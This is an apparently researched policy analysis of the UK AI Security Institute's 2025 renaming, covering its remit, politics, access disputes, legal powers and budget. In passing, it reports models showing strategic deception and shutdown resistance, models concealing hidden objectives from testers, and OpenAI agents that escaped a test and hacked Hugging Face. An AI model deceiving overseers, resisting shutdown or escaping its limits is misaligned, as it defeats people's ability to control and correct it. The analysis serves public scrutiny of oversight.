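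*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights' September report, credited the government with important steps on national security but found the law on other harms "patchy and confused". The committee had heard evidence of AI that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately harm ethnic minorities. It wrote that some people will suffer harm and get no redress because no single body co-ordinates regulation, and it called for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. This evidence seems to support Birtwistle's warning that nobody would take over the work the institute dropped. However, the committee's proposals suggest that keeping bias in the institute's remit would not have filled the gap, because the institute cannot compel anyone to act.

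### Ties to defence

AI Now's response to the renaming concerned a subject the institute might take on, the use of frontier AI in defence. Khlaaf, its chief AI scientist, read the partnership with Dstl as a sign that the government was turning to this use, and did not mention bias. Large AI companies had just announced a series of moves into national security. Their models have weaknesses that hackers can exploit, and an adversary may be able to extract sensitive data from a model trained on it. Khlaaf welcomed the chance that the institute would investigate such risks, but feared "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would clear the systems too early, and argued that evaluation had to be independent and kept apart from partnerships with industry.

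The longer argument relies on the idea of a risk threshold, the level of danger above which somebody must act. Khlaaf and Myers West take it from Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who became a pioneer of risk analysis. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. He thought experts should measure a risk and society should decide how much of it to bear. Nobody has agreed such limits for AI, and Khlaaf and Myers West argue that companies and AI safety groups have set their own, looser standards, citing a race with China. On this view, putting "safety" back in the institute's name would not help, because people in AI had already stopped using the word in its engineering sense.

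Their examples are mostly American, so they are weak evidence of what British officials planned. Kyle's plan for Dstl concerned scientific abilities that people could misuse. He did not give the institute the separate job of deciding whether the armed forces can rely on a model. The point about independence is harder to dismiss. In the written statement headed AI Security Institute, Kyle called the institute's work "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with the leading companies, which is close to the arrangement Khlaaf warned against.

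### Failures without an attacker

The Center for AI Policy accepted the government's wish to fight misuse but asked about risks that don't involve misuse. It understood the new remit as covering only harms with "a clear perpetrator", and compared this to vetting an aeroplane's pilot and ignoring the aeroplane. An AI system that runs a water supply, an electricity grid or a trading floor can do great damage by malfunctioning, even if no criminal or foreign power is involved. The group wrote that models had already shown strategic deception and resistance to being shut down, and that people were likely to hand them more and more decisions.

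Accidents of this kind were central to early technical research on AI safety. Lin and colleagues point to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and others, which concentrated on harmful side effects, unsafe exploration and the difficulty of supervising a system at scale, and treated malicious actors as a matter for a closely related field. The British government's definition of AI safety also covered accidental harm, and Rough (2026) was still giving MPs that definition in *AI safety* in October 2026.

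Even so, the Center for AI Policy thought arguing over the name was a waste of time. It told American politicians they could make the same change, as long as their own institute kept working against both misuse and technical failure. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, took a similar view. MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit* quotes him as saying that "the title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on".

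The group wrote on 14 February and seems to have taken the press release's list of dangers as complete. Kyle's other texts did cover risks from the systems themselves, so the fear about wording was largely mistaken. But official wording doesn't determine how much staff time those risks get. The group was also concerned about more than loss of control. A model that misreads a sensor and shuts down a power station is unreliable rather than out of control, and later official descriptions of the institute's work cover such failures much less.

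Narayan's remarks gave people who fear catastrophe a better reason for concern than the new name did. In the February 2026 session, he told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the Bletchley summit had been an "insular, elite conversation" about very long-term risk. He said governments now talked more about harms people already experience, such as those to children and to women and girls, and he called this shift helpful. But he was speaking about international summits, and he cited the institute and its new alignment fund as proof of Britain's commitment.

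### The academic critiques of 2026

Two papers from the spring of 2026 treat the renaming as part of a larger change. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) describe a retreat from checking for catastrophic risk. They argue that laws and official guidelines increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, while testers mostly observe what a model does. A model that conceals an objective during a test produces the same results as a model without one, so more tests of the same kind will not distinguish them. Testers would also need to look inside the model, for example with linear probes, which are simple programs that try to read a particular property from a model's internal activity.

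That argument does not depend on the institute's name. Seth and Sankarapu's evidence that institutions have retreated, however, consists mostly of names: the British change, the replacement of the American AI Safety Institute by CAISI, and a series of summits whose theme went from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact". They concede that each change had its own cause. They also report that the British institute was among the testers that had expanded their access to models before release, which is surprising if institutions were retreating. Their account of what tests can establish also fits poorly with Kyle's choice of subjects, because they consider observing behaviour good enough to measure bias, which ministers told the institute to leave alone, but too weak to rule out hidden objectives, which ministers wanted it to worry about.

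In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) asks whether the institute has lost legitimacy. Rost assesses six arrangements for governing AI, from American sentencing software to companies' voluntary promises, against six questions from political theory, and grades each arrangement on each question as strong, adequate, strained or failing. Rost grades the institute "strained" on legitimacy (whether the public receives reasons it could accept) and non-domination (whether people can challenge decisions that affect them), partly because bias and wider social harms were removed from its remit. Its resilience is also "strained", partly because politicians changed its scope.

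Rost's evidence goes beyond the name. It includes parliamentary scrutiny and the institute's own publications, which earn the institute an "adequate" for accountability. But Rost acknowledges that the grades are one analyst's reading of documents, and does not compare the staff's work before and after February 2025. Rost writes that the mandate "shifted twice in 15 months" yet describes a single change of subject, from broad safety to national security, which the new name then confirmed. Much of the case against the institute also predates the renaming. The institute never had a statutory basis, and its only "failing" grade, for the power to correct or halt a dangerous system, reflects its lack of legal authority over companies.

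MPs who examined the same problem in November 2026 agreed about the powers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) counts loss of control among the main dangers and lists ten gaps in Britain's defences. These include the lack of any legal right to examine a model, of compulsory incident reporting and of a power to stop a release, but not a remit that is too narrow.

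### What each complaint predicts

If these critics were right, the institute's work after February 2025 should show it.

| Complaint | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The institute abandoned bias and social harms | It closes projects or moves staff off them, and no other public body tests frontier models for unequal treatment | It goes on publishing research on bias or other harms to society |
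| Defence ties lead to lax approval of military AI | Officials cite its tests as grounds for using models in defence | Its work with Dstl stays with weapons knowledge and similar dangers |
| "Security" leaves out failures of the system itself | Work on misuse grows while work on loss of control and accidents shrinks | Tests for deception, sabotage or resistance to oversight continue or expand |
| Governments are retreating from checks for catastrophe | It loses access before release, or relies on outward behaviour alone | It keeps that access and also studies what happens inside models |

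Bias is the hardest of these to judge. The institute's first published results contained no tests for it, so an absence of such tests after February 2025 would fit both Birtwistle's account and Kyle's claim that the staff had never focused on bias. Plans that the institute had announced and then dropped would be stronger evidence of a narrower remit. Labels can also mislead, because different people might classify a study of how chatbots manipulate people under crime, security or societal impacts.

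Counting projects on loss of control is not enough to settle whether the remit was narrowed, because a growing institute can do more work on every subject while giving one of them a smaller share. The Center for AI Policy's complaint also covers ordinary mistakes by a model, such as one that makes an electricity grid fail. That risk needs separate attention, because a long list of studies on deception and escape would answer most of the complaint but not this part.

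## The view that the name was chosen for political reasons

People who think ministers chose the new name for political reasons say they wanted a word that was unlikely to offend Washington or business. Donald Trump's new administration disliked talk of "AI safety", which it linked with regulation and censorship, and a British institute with that phrase in its name might have struggled to get American help. Keir Starmer's Labour government was also relying on AI for economic growth and did not want its best-known AI body to sound as if it existed to slow the technology down.

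This view is compatible with everything Kyle said about continuity, because ministers could have chosen the word "security" for its effect on others without changing any of the institute's tests. A list of the institute's projects therefore cannot show whether the view is correct. The relevant evidence is the order of events, the reasons ministers gave, and how American officials and companies treated the institute afterwards.

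### From the growth plan to the American renaming

On 13 January 2025 the government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, fifty recommendations by Matt Clifford, who had prepared the Bletchley summit for Sunak and now advised Starmer. Most concerned computing power, data, skills and the use of AI in public services. A month later the department tied the renaming to this plan. Its press release, reproduced in *UK AI Security Institute established* by ADS Group, a trade association for defence and aerospace companies, placed the announcement "just weeks after" the government's "new blueprint for AI". According to the release, the renamed institute would "boost public confidence in AI and drive its uptake across the economy".

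Ministers had been making that argument since 2023, so it did not require a new name. In mid-January, Clifford's plan, the government's growth strategy, referred approvingly to the AI Safety Institute by that name. Clifford apparently saw no conflict then between growth and the word "safety".

Trump returned to office a week after the plan came out and quickly rescinded Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safeguards. On 10 and 11 February, governments met in Paris for the AI Action Summit, a successor to the Bletchley summit. France, India, China and other countries endorsed its declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025), the Fortune article that took the new name as a sign of retreating from concern about loss of control, reported that many people had expected the American refusal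 because the text referred to inclusion and digital divides, but that the British refusal surprised them.

The British government said its concerns about the Paris declaration were about "global governance" and national security. That may be the whole explanation. Officials who were about to put "security" in the institute's name could well have found the declaration weak on security. The British and American governments may also have rejected it for different reasons, since the reasons they gave in Paris differed.

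At the summit, the American Vice President, JD Vance, said he had not come "to talk about AI safety" but about "AI opportunity". Meyer heard "a very similar note" in Kyle's statement two days later that the changes would help "unleash AI and grow the economy". But Vance's speech can hardly have caused the renaming. By 13 February the department had prepared a press release, a minister's speech, a plan for a joint team with the Home Office and a supportive quotation from Hogarth, which would usually take civil servants more than 48 hours. If ministers were responding to Washington, it was to an attitude they had known about since at least Trump's first days in office.

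The department announced an agreement with Anthropic alongside the new name. They would explore how Anthropic's AI model, Claude, could improve public services and scientific research. The government would also use Anthropic's Economic Index, which draws on anonymised conversations with Claude to estimate how people use AI at work. Meyer found no mention of financial terms. To a sceptic, the government seems to have been seeking Anthropic's favour on the same day that it softened the name of the institute that examines the company.

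But the agreement was not exclusive, and the government said it would seek similar ones with other leading companies. Dropping the word "safety" would also be an odd way to please Anthropic, which has built much of its reputation on safety. The agreement did create a conflict of interest unrelated to the name, because the same department now hoped to use Anthropic's products and was responsible for the people who tested them.

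In June 2025 the American Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and told the centre to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. The British change came nearly four months earlier, so the American one cannot have prompted it. But the American change does suggest that British ministers had judged the mood in Washington correctly, if they were trying to. A less political explanation is that both governments thought such a body would be most useful testing for weapons and hacking risks. Lutnick's complaint also shows that the word "security" did not guarantee American approval, since he objected to what officials had done in the name of national security.

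In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its British and American members had already done the same, so the old name no longer described the membership. The new name describes the members' joint technical work, and it also avoids a word that one of the most powerful members had rejected. It is unclear from the name alone which consideration mattered more.

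### Stated motives and inferred ones

The government was open about the growth motive. The press release had "unleash growth" in its title, and Kyle told Parliament in the written statement headed AI Security Institute that a deep understanding of AI would make British people "the first to benefit from the new era of wealth and prosperity". Ministers clearly wanted the public to associate the institute with confidence in AI. It is less clear whether they thought the word "safety" reduced that confidence, since Kyle never said so.

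The idea that ministers chose the name to please the American government is an inference. Meyer was suitably cautious, writing that the change "appears to be" part of a strategy of "falling into lockstep" with Trump. None of the reasons Kyle gave for the new name concerned Washington, but that is weak evidence either way, because ministers would be unlikely to admit such a motive in public.

Kyle's change of vocabulary between December 2024 and February 2025 somewhat supports the inference, because Trump took office in between. But Trump had already won the election when Kyle praised the institute's "safety work" in December, so if Kyle was worried about the next administration, he could have changed his wording then. He was also still new to the job and might have changed his mind over the winter.

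Other evidence suggests that American opinion influenced British AI policy in this period. *AI report card update* (2026), a review of the previous year by the law firm Lewis Silkin, described a "Washington effect" that had discouraged other countries, most visibly Britain, from regulating AI. This is a legal commentary on legislation and does not mention the institute's name, but it makes it more believable that ministers who were weighing American reactions to a bill would also have weighed them when choosing the name.

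If ministers dropped "safety" only to suit Washington, they had less reason to avoid the word once they were willing to disagree with Washington in public. This is roughly what happened under a different Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. In November 2026 he proposed an international agreement "on AI safety", the Manchester Compact, and the Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency. But Burnham kept the institute's newer name. American officials had also become more interested in testing by then, so the return of the word is weaker evidence about what ministers were thinking in February 2025.

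### How voluntary access works

If a company consents, staff of the AI Security Institute test its model early enough for the company to fix any weaknesses they find before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that these tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities.

Companies rarely explain in detail why they agree to testing, but the benefits are easy to see. They get skilled testers for free. The institute works with Britain's defence laboratory and its cyber security agency, which know things about weapons and hostile states that a private company cannot easily learn. A company can tell customers that a government has examined its model. It may also hope that successful voluntary testing will make Parliament less likely to legislate.

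Companies that cooperate with the institute also face delays, give up staff time and risk leaks about unreleased products. A company that finds this too burdensome can withdraw without penalty. The institute's name probably has little effect on whether companies cooperate. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did so under both names.

These calculations assume that the company is free to decide. From the summer of 2026 that was no longer entirely true.

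### The dispute of autumn 2026

The American government had begun to take testing seriously that spring, after Anthropic's Mythos model showed an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws. In early May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported a plan for the Pentagon to test models before government bodies used them, and described the administration as rethinking its "hard line" against safety measures. The next day, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI.

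American officials then began to influence who else could use the models. Anthropic revoked access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models under a Commerce Department directive, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI accepted a limited release for its next model, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model" for launches. The Commerce Department feared that users could get round the safeguards in Anthropic's models. It later allowed access again, according to Jones' *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026). By August, both companies needed the administration's approval for the partners they gave early access, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. The White House called this arrangement voluntary,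 but CNBC's sources disagreed.

The British institute was affected in early September, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations without submitting it to the institute first. Jones reported that the company had never bypassed the institute in this way before. Anthropic said it was working with the American government to widen access as quickly as possible, and the Cabinet Office replied that the institute still collaborated closely with the company.

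The public could buy the same model under the name Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) explains that the two versions differ only in their safeguards, and that the company designed those on Mythos to allow work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. The institute could therefore examine Fable as a customer, but it could not use Mythos, which made it easier to see what the model could do in two of the fields that concern the institute most.

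British and American leaders openly disagreed about AI later that month. On 22 September Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence". Hours later Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" for global standards, which Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* said put him on a "collision course" with Trump. Burnham could have taken a stronger position. Wingate (2026), in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, reported the same day that Britain had not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for AI to stay under human control.

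On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, says Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior American official. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the President on cyber security. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment.

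The American official gave two reasons. The administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. This concern is reasonable for a model that can find unknown software flaws, because defenders need time to fix them before more people can use the model. The official also said the policy was "because they're American companies", and that it applied to every new frontier model. The second reason is a claim to control the technology, and would apply even if the models were harmless.

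Reports differ on which models the request affected.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Reported access for the institute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Astra | 3 September | Jones reports that the institute tested it in the week of its release |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Early September | Anthropic did not provide it |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Kelly counts it as a second model that Anthropic held back; Stan names only Mythos 5.1 |
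| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Kelly links the request to them; OpenAI did not confirm this |

Only the withholding of Mythos 5.1 is well established. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connected the request with the three models the companies launched two days before Politico's story. The Astra case is harder to reconcile with a policy covering every model, because OpenAI itself rated Astra's hacking ability "critical". American agencies may have finished reviewing Astra before the British tests began, or the administration may have applied its policy unevenly.

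The quarrel at the United Nations does not explain the dispute, since Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 about three weeks earlier. Butcher (2026) writes in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that a White House order prompted Anthropic to restrict the model. That sequence may be wrong for the same reason, though officials might have made the request privately before reporters heard of it. Butcher also says that the White House "ordered" the companies to stop sharing, whereas Politico and Reuters described a request. The difference may not have mattered much to companies that needed the administration's approval to give other partners access.

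The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had changed its mind. Butcher, summarizing the story, credits private lobbying by Narayan and says the institute regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Reuters, in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), treats the decision as part of a softer American attitude to international safety work. Two days earlier, Trump's AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents. Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, so the early accounts of the reversal relied on one newspaper's reporting.

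Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the report of the request and the report that access had returned. For Mythos 5.1, the gap was more than a month. In a year when developers released new models every few weeks, a month's delay can mean that the institute examines a model after people have started using it.

The episode counts against the idea that security language wins American cooperation. The institute had used its new name for nineteen months, and Kyle had praised American companies in the speech that introduced it. American officials still cut off some of the institute's access, and gave security as a reason. The security language may in some ways have worked against Britain. If everyone agrees that a model is a matter of national security, its home government has a strong argument for deciding which foreigners may see it. But nobody can know how the administration would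 have treated an "AI Safety Institute", and it might have refused access for longer.

### Whether the institute should have legal powers

Labour came to power on a 2024 manifesto that pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. According to Chambers' *UK AI bill loading considerations for general counsel*, an earlier version of the planned bill would have required companies to submit models to the institute for evaluation. If Parliament had passed that version, the institute would have relied much less on companies' goodwill.

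The government's enthusiasm for AI legislation then faded. Asked about giving the institute binding powers, Lloyd said in an October 2025 parliamentary answer, headed AI Security Institute, that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. In December, Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor as Technology Secretary, all but confirmed that there would be no AI bill. Influence Online's *December AI policy update* (2025) listed what ministers would rely on instead: the Online Safety Act, an amendment on child sexual abuse material, and the institute's continuing work. Kyle had planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, but its work was now part of the case for not legislating. According to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, the King's Speech of May 2026, which sets out the government's programme for the parliamentary session, did not mention further AI regulation.

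Supporters of a statute argue that public protection should not depend on what a company finds convenient. In a Lords debate in January 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026), a peer called the renaming inexplicable because it muddled "two distinct concepts", and said that "voluntary approaches are failing". The peer wanted legislation with clear mandates before AI overtakes human abilities. Ritchie argues that the manifesto's promise rested on dangers that were hypothetical in 2024 but have since become real, citing the thousands of unknown software flaws that Mythos found. A legal duty would also treat companies equally, whereas under the voluntary system a developer that opens its models to inspection accepts costs and delays that a less cooperative rival avoids.

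This case grew stronger in July 2026, when several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. On 4 September Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient, in a letter published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She also questioned the close ties between officials and the industry. She called it a "clear conflict of interest" that Clifford, the author of the growth plan, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. His appointment is little evidence of why ministers renamed the institute eighteen months earlier, but it does show that the voluntary system depends on the goodwill of a small group of people.

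Three days later, speakers at an event in Parliament called for the institute to be put on a statutory footing and for advanced AI to be licensed, according to *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* (Figueiredo, 2026). In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee treated the lack of statutory powers for access to models as a separate gap from the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims. The distinction is useful because a right of access would not by itself settle what counts as adequate proof of safety.

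The best argument for keeping the system voluntary is that companies may share more with a partner than with an enforcer. A developer that expects to be penalised for speaking frankly about a weakness will disclose only what its lawyers say it must. Under a mandatory system, the institute's staff might also spend more time on procedure and less on research. Britain has limited bargaining power too, since most leading developers are American and could delay a British launch if testing became onerous. In a Lords speech recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026), a peer praised the institute as it was and favoured a short law requiring existing regulators to apply common principles.

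The autumn dispute gives only limited support to the case for a statute. A British law could require any company that sells a frontier model in Britain to submit it for testing first. Anthropic was supplying Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so such a law would not have covered it. If American law forbade a company to share a model abroad, the company would probably obey and stay out of the British market. A statute would be more useful against a company that preferred not to cooperate, or against Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. If a foreign government blocks access, Britain needs an agreement with that government.

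*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the government refused to support a private member's bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI, but was "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks. Narayan (2026) told the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, on 23 September that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October, after access returned, Narayan prepared to announce amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would tighten the duty on operators of critical infrastructure to report AI-related breaches. None of this would give the institute a right to examine a model.

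On 30 November, Burnham gave the clearest account of the government's position when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, which is made up of Commons committee chairs. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, he wanted independent experts to be able to check how developers manage risk and suggested that they might work inside the companies' laboratories. His office's statement that day was worded as an invitation, saying he had "asked" companies to be transparent and was "offering" them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

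When asked about an AI bill, Burnham indicated that governments should first agree on common principles. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that he hoped for agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027 but accepted that governments might have to act sooner. At the start of December 2026, the government had no timetable for a bill, and developers could still refuse the institute access to an unreleased model.

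## How the stated remit, money and staff compare before and after

If the government narrowed the institute's remit in February 2025, some subjects should disappear from its official descriptions after that date, whereas a change of name alone should leave the same subjects in place, perhaps under different headings. Official documents are less useful for judging the political view, but they show whether officials stopped using the word "safety". Three descriptions are detailed enough to compare: the founding paper of November 2023, the research agenda of May 2025, and the institute's website as of November 2026.

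### The founding paper of 2023

The UK government's founding paper gave the institute a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. The mission was not specific to any one danger, so it covered any new AI ability that might surprise a government. Donelan's foreword compared the release of ChatGPT to the 1957 launch of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that startled the West.

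The institute's three functions were testing, research, and passing information between governments, companies, academics and the public. The government suggested a way for the public and academics to report harms from systems already in use. The government's examples of possible research included ways to check training data for bias and to stop personalised assistants from showing people only what they already agree with.

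For the tests, officials set out four areas:

- **Dual-use capabilities** are abilities with both good and harmful uses. The paper listed help with cybercrime, with biology and chemistry, and with getting hold of weapons, but also persuasion and large disinformation campaigns.
- **Societal impacts** covered psychological effects, loss of privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, discrimination, and damage to democracy and trust in institutions.
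- **System safety and security** meant finding out how well a model's safeguards stand up to attack.
- **Loss of control** meant looking for abilities such as deceiving human operators, making copies of itself without help, and adapting when people try to intervene. Officials also wanted to track whether people could use AI systems to build more powerful ones.

The government did not promise to test for all of this. It said early tests would "likely" cover the four areas, and it expected the list to grow. The paper's statement that "Both AI safety and security are in scope" helps Kyle's case, but it doesn't establish Hogarth's later claim that security was the main purpose. The paper's list also gave biased outputs the same standing as loss of control.

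### The research agenda of 2025

The AI Security Institute published its research agenda in early May 2025, less than three months after the renaming. By then it had adopted its present mission of giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks from AI. The mission no longer mentioned "humanity", and governments had become the main audience. The minister Feryal Clark described the mission in almost the same words in an answer to MPs that July (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*, 2025).

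The institute's plans for using its findings changed in the same direction. It wanted to keep officials informed, mainly in the British and American governments and the national security agencies. It also planned to turn research into international standards and help developers fix problems in their models. The agenda contains nothing like the 2023 idea that the public might report harms to the institute.

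The agenda lists six subjects for research on risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Two more teams worked on methods, one on the statistics of testing and the other on drawing out a model's full abilities. Another three worked on solutions: safeguards, alignment, and control, which means limiting the damage an AI system could do even if it were trying to cause harm.

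The table compares the agenda with the founding paper and with the seven example research areas on the AI Security Institute's website. "Named" means the document mentions the subject directly, "implied" means a broader phrase covers it, and "absent" means neither is true.

| Subject | Founding paper, 2023 | Research agenda, 2025 | Website, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological misuse | Named | Named | Implied |
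| Cyber misuse | Named | Named | Named |
| Criminal misuse | Implied | Named | Implied |
| Safeguards | Named | Named | Named |
| Loss of control | Named | Named | Named |
| Alignment | Implied | Named | Named |
| Manipulation | Named | Named | Named |
| Bias | Named | Absent | Absent |
| Resilience of society | Implied | Named | Named |

Some of these labels are debatable. Crime and alignment are both labelled "implied" for the founding paper, crime because the paper mentions only cybercrime, and alignment because it promised research on "novel approaches to safer AI systems" without using the word "alignment". In 2026, the only reference to chemical, biological and criminal misuse is the word "misuse" in a question about how well safeguards work.

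### What disappeared and what arrived

Bias is the only subject in the table that the government named in 2023 and the institute then left out of both later documents. Officials had discussed it in the founding paper's introduction, testing plans, ideas for research tools and definitions. The institute also dropped discrimination and nearly dropped privacy, although it planned to measure how well a chatbot could manipulate people into giving up personal information.

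Secrecy is unlikely to be the reason. The institute warned that it could not publish all its methods and aims, but it still named dual-use science as a subject while withholding the details of that work. Research on bias is not sensitive in the same way, and the department published the results of its own bias research grants later that year.

The institute said it chose to study risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced models made worse, and that a government body was well placed to reduce. Bias might not meet the second criterion, since much older and simpler software is biased too. But the institute did not apply its criteria very strictly. It planned to study the one-sided emotional bonds that people form with chatbots, and whether advice from AI models on health, relationships or careers leaves people better or worse off.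 If those subjects qualified, a model that gives worse medical advice to some patients than to others could have qualified too. Kyle's statement that the institute would not focus on bias therefore explains the omission better than the published criteria do.

The documents support Birtwistle on this subject, but they don't support a broader claim that the institute gave up on harms to society. Manipulation now had its own team, and societal resilience was "a new research activity for 2025". The resilience team planned to use usage data, interviews and case studies to follow how businesses, organisations and individuals were using AI. Its list of large-scale risks included people relying too much on AI, markets becoming unstable as AI agents interact, and job losses.

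The resilience team's list also included dangers to health from unreliable outputs, and to essential infrastructure from AI built into its core systems. The Center for AI Policy had feared that a "security" institute would ignore such failures, which involve no attacker. The stated remit did cover them, but the team planned to gather evidence about them across society, which is different from testing whether a particular model would make a dangerous mistake in a power station.

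The kinds of AI system that the institute covered also changed. The founding paper included general-purpose models and specialised systems that could do great harm. The published parts of the 2025 agenda are almost entirely about frontier models. This change moved the institute further from the specialised software that concerned Birtwistle.

The agenda's opening summary does not mention the social research. It gives four examples of the most serious risks: cyber-attacks, chemical and biological weapons, crime, and autonomous systems. Baroness Lloyd repeated these to Parliament in October 2025, in an answer headed "AI Security Institute". The list was not meant to be complete, but it suggests which subjects ministers and managers wanted people to associate with the institute.

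The institute did not quite agree with Kyle that its work "won't change". In the agenda, it wrote that it had "evolved and sharpened" its programme as AI advanced and in response to "government and international priorities". The agenda doesn't identify which changes came from ministers and which from the staff. Writing as the institute's director that December, Beaumont (2025) said in *Our 2025 year in review* that its mission had "sharpened and accelerated".

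### "Safety" after the renaming

Officials kept using the word "safety" after the renaming. In the 2025 agenda, the institute called itself the world's largest government team working on "AI safety and security research". In July 2026, DSIT (2026) used similar terms in its annual report for 2025 to 2026. In autumn 2026, the institute's home page still referred to making advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial". An exception is the UK government's official biography of the institute's interim director, *Adam Beaumont*, which describes the institute's subject simply as "the security risks posed by artificial intelligence".

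If ministers wanted to remove the word "safety", they made little effort to do so. This weakens the strongest version of the political view, that the word itself had become unacceptable. It is weaker evidence against the milder version, because many people in Washington and in business will see the institute's name but never read its research agenda.

The safeguards team planned research on attacks against AI systems themselves, the only thing the founding paper meant by "security". These include data poisoning, where an attacker slips harmful material into the data a model learns from, and prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text an AI system will read. But most of the institute's work still fits the paper's definition of safety better. The government kept most of the work and widened the meaning of "security" to cover it.

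The examples on the 2026 website are even further from the ordinary meaning of "security". Three of the seven (alignment, control and autonomy) are about whether AI systems behave as intended and stay under human direction. Only one, cyber misuse, is about a particular kind of wrongdoing by people. Narayan had included loss of control in the institute's role the previous December, when he told MPs that it was there to build an evidence base on models behaving in unintended ways.

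The website lists only examples, so the institute may still work on subjects it omits. The site has no separate entry for chemical and biological weapons, yet DSIT's annual report, published four months earlier, highlighted the institute's reviews of what AI can do in chemistry and biology. The absence of bias from the website is therefore weak evidence by itself that the institute has dropped the subject. Its absence from the much longer research agenda, after a minister had said the institute would not focus on it, is stronger evidence.

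### The budget

No published figure suggests that the government cut the institute's funding when it changed the name. In 2023 the government promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, if the institute still needed the money. The founding paper does not state the annual amount, so readers cannot use it to check whether later governments kept the promise in full.

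In June 2025 the Treasury set departments' budgets for several years ahead. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the institute would get £240 million of the £2 billion for carrying out the AI Opportunities Action Plan. The government was therefore funding the institute as part of its growth plan, which fits the argument that ministers valued it partly for making people more willing to use AI. The UK government's list of research allocations gives the same figure, and DSIT's annual report places it within the research budget for the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30, an average of £60 million a year.

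The institute's website gives a slightly higher figure, £66 million a year. The difference might be money from outside the research budget, or the website's figure might be older. The page lists Leung as vice-chair, so somebody updated it after September 2026, but it still places the institute in DSIT.

The largest increase came in October 2026. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the institute would receive an additional £120 million to test AI systems, carry out research and develop technical standards. The effect on its annual budget depends on how quickly it spends the money. If spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, for example, the money would add £40 million a year to the earlier average of £60 million.

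The institute's budget is a poor measure of what the government spends on any one risk. In the same package, the Treasury promised £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, and £10 million a year for work on how AI will change jobs. Both subjects overlap with the institute's work, so ministers could spend more on either without giving more money to the institute's biology team or its small resilience team.

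| Year | Money | Technical staff | Leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
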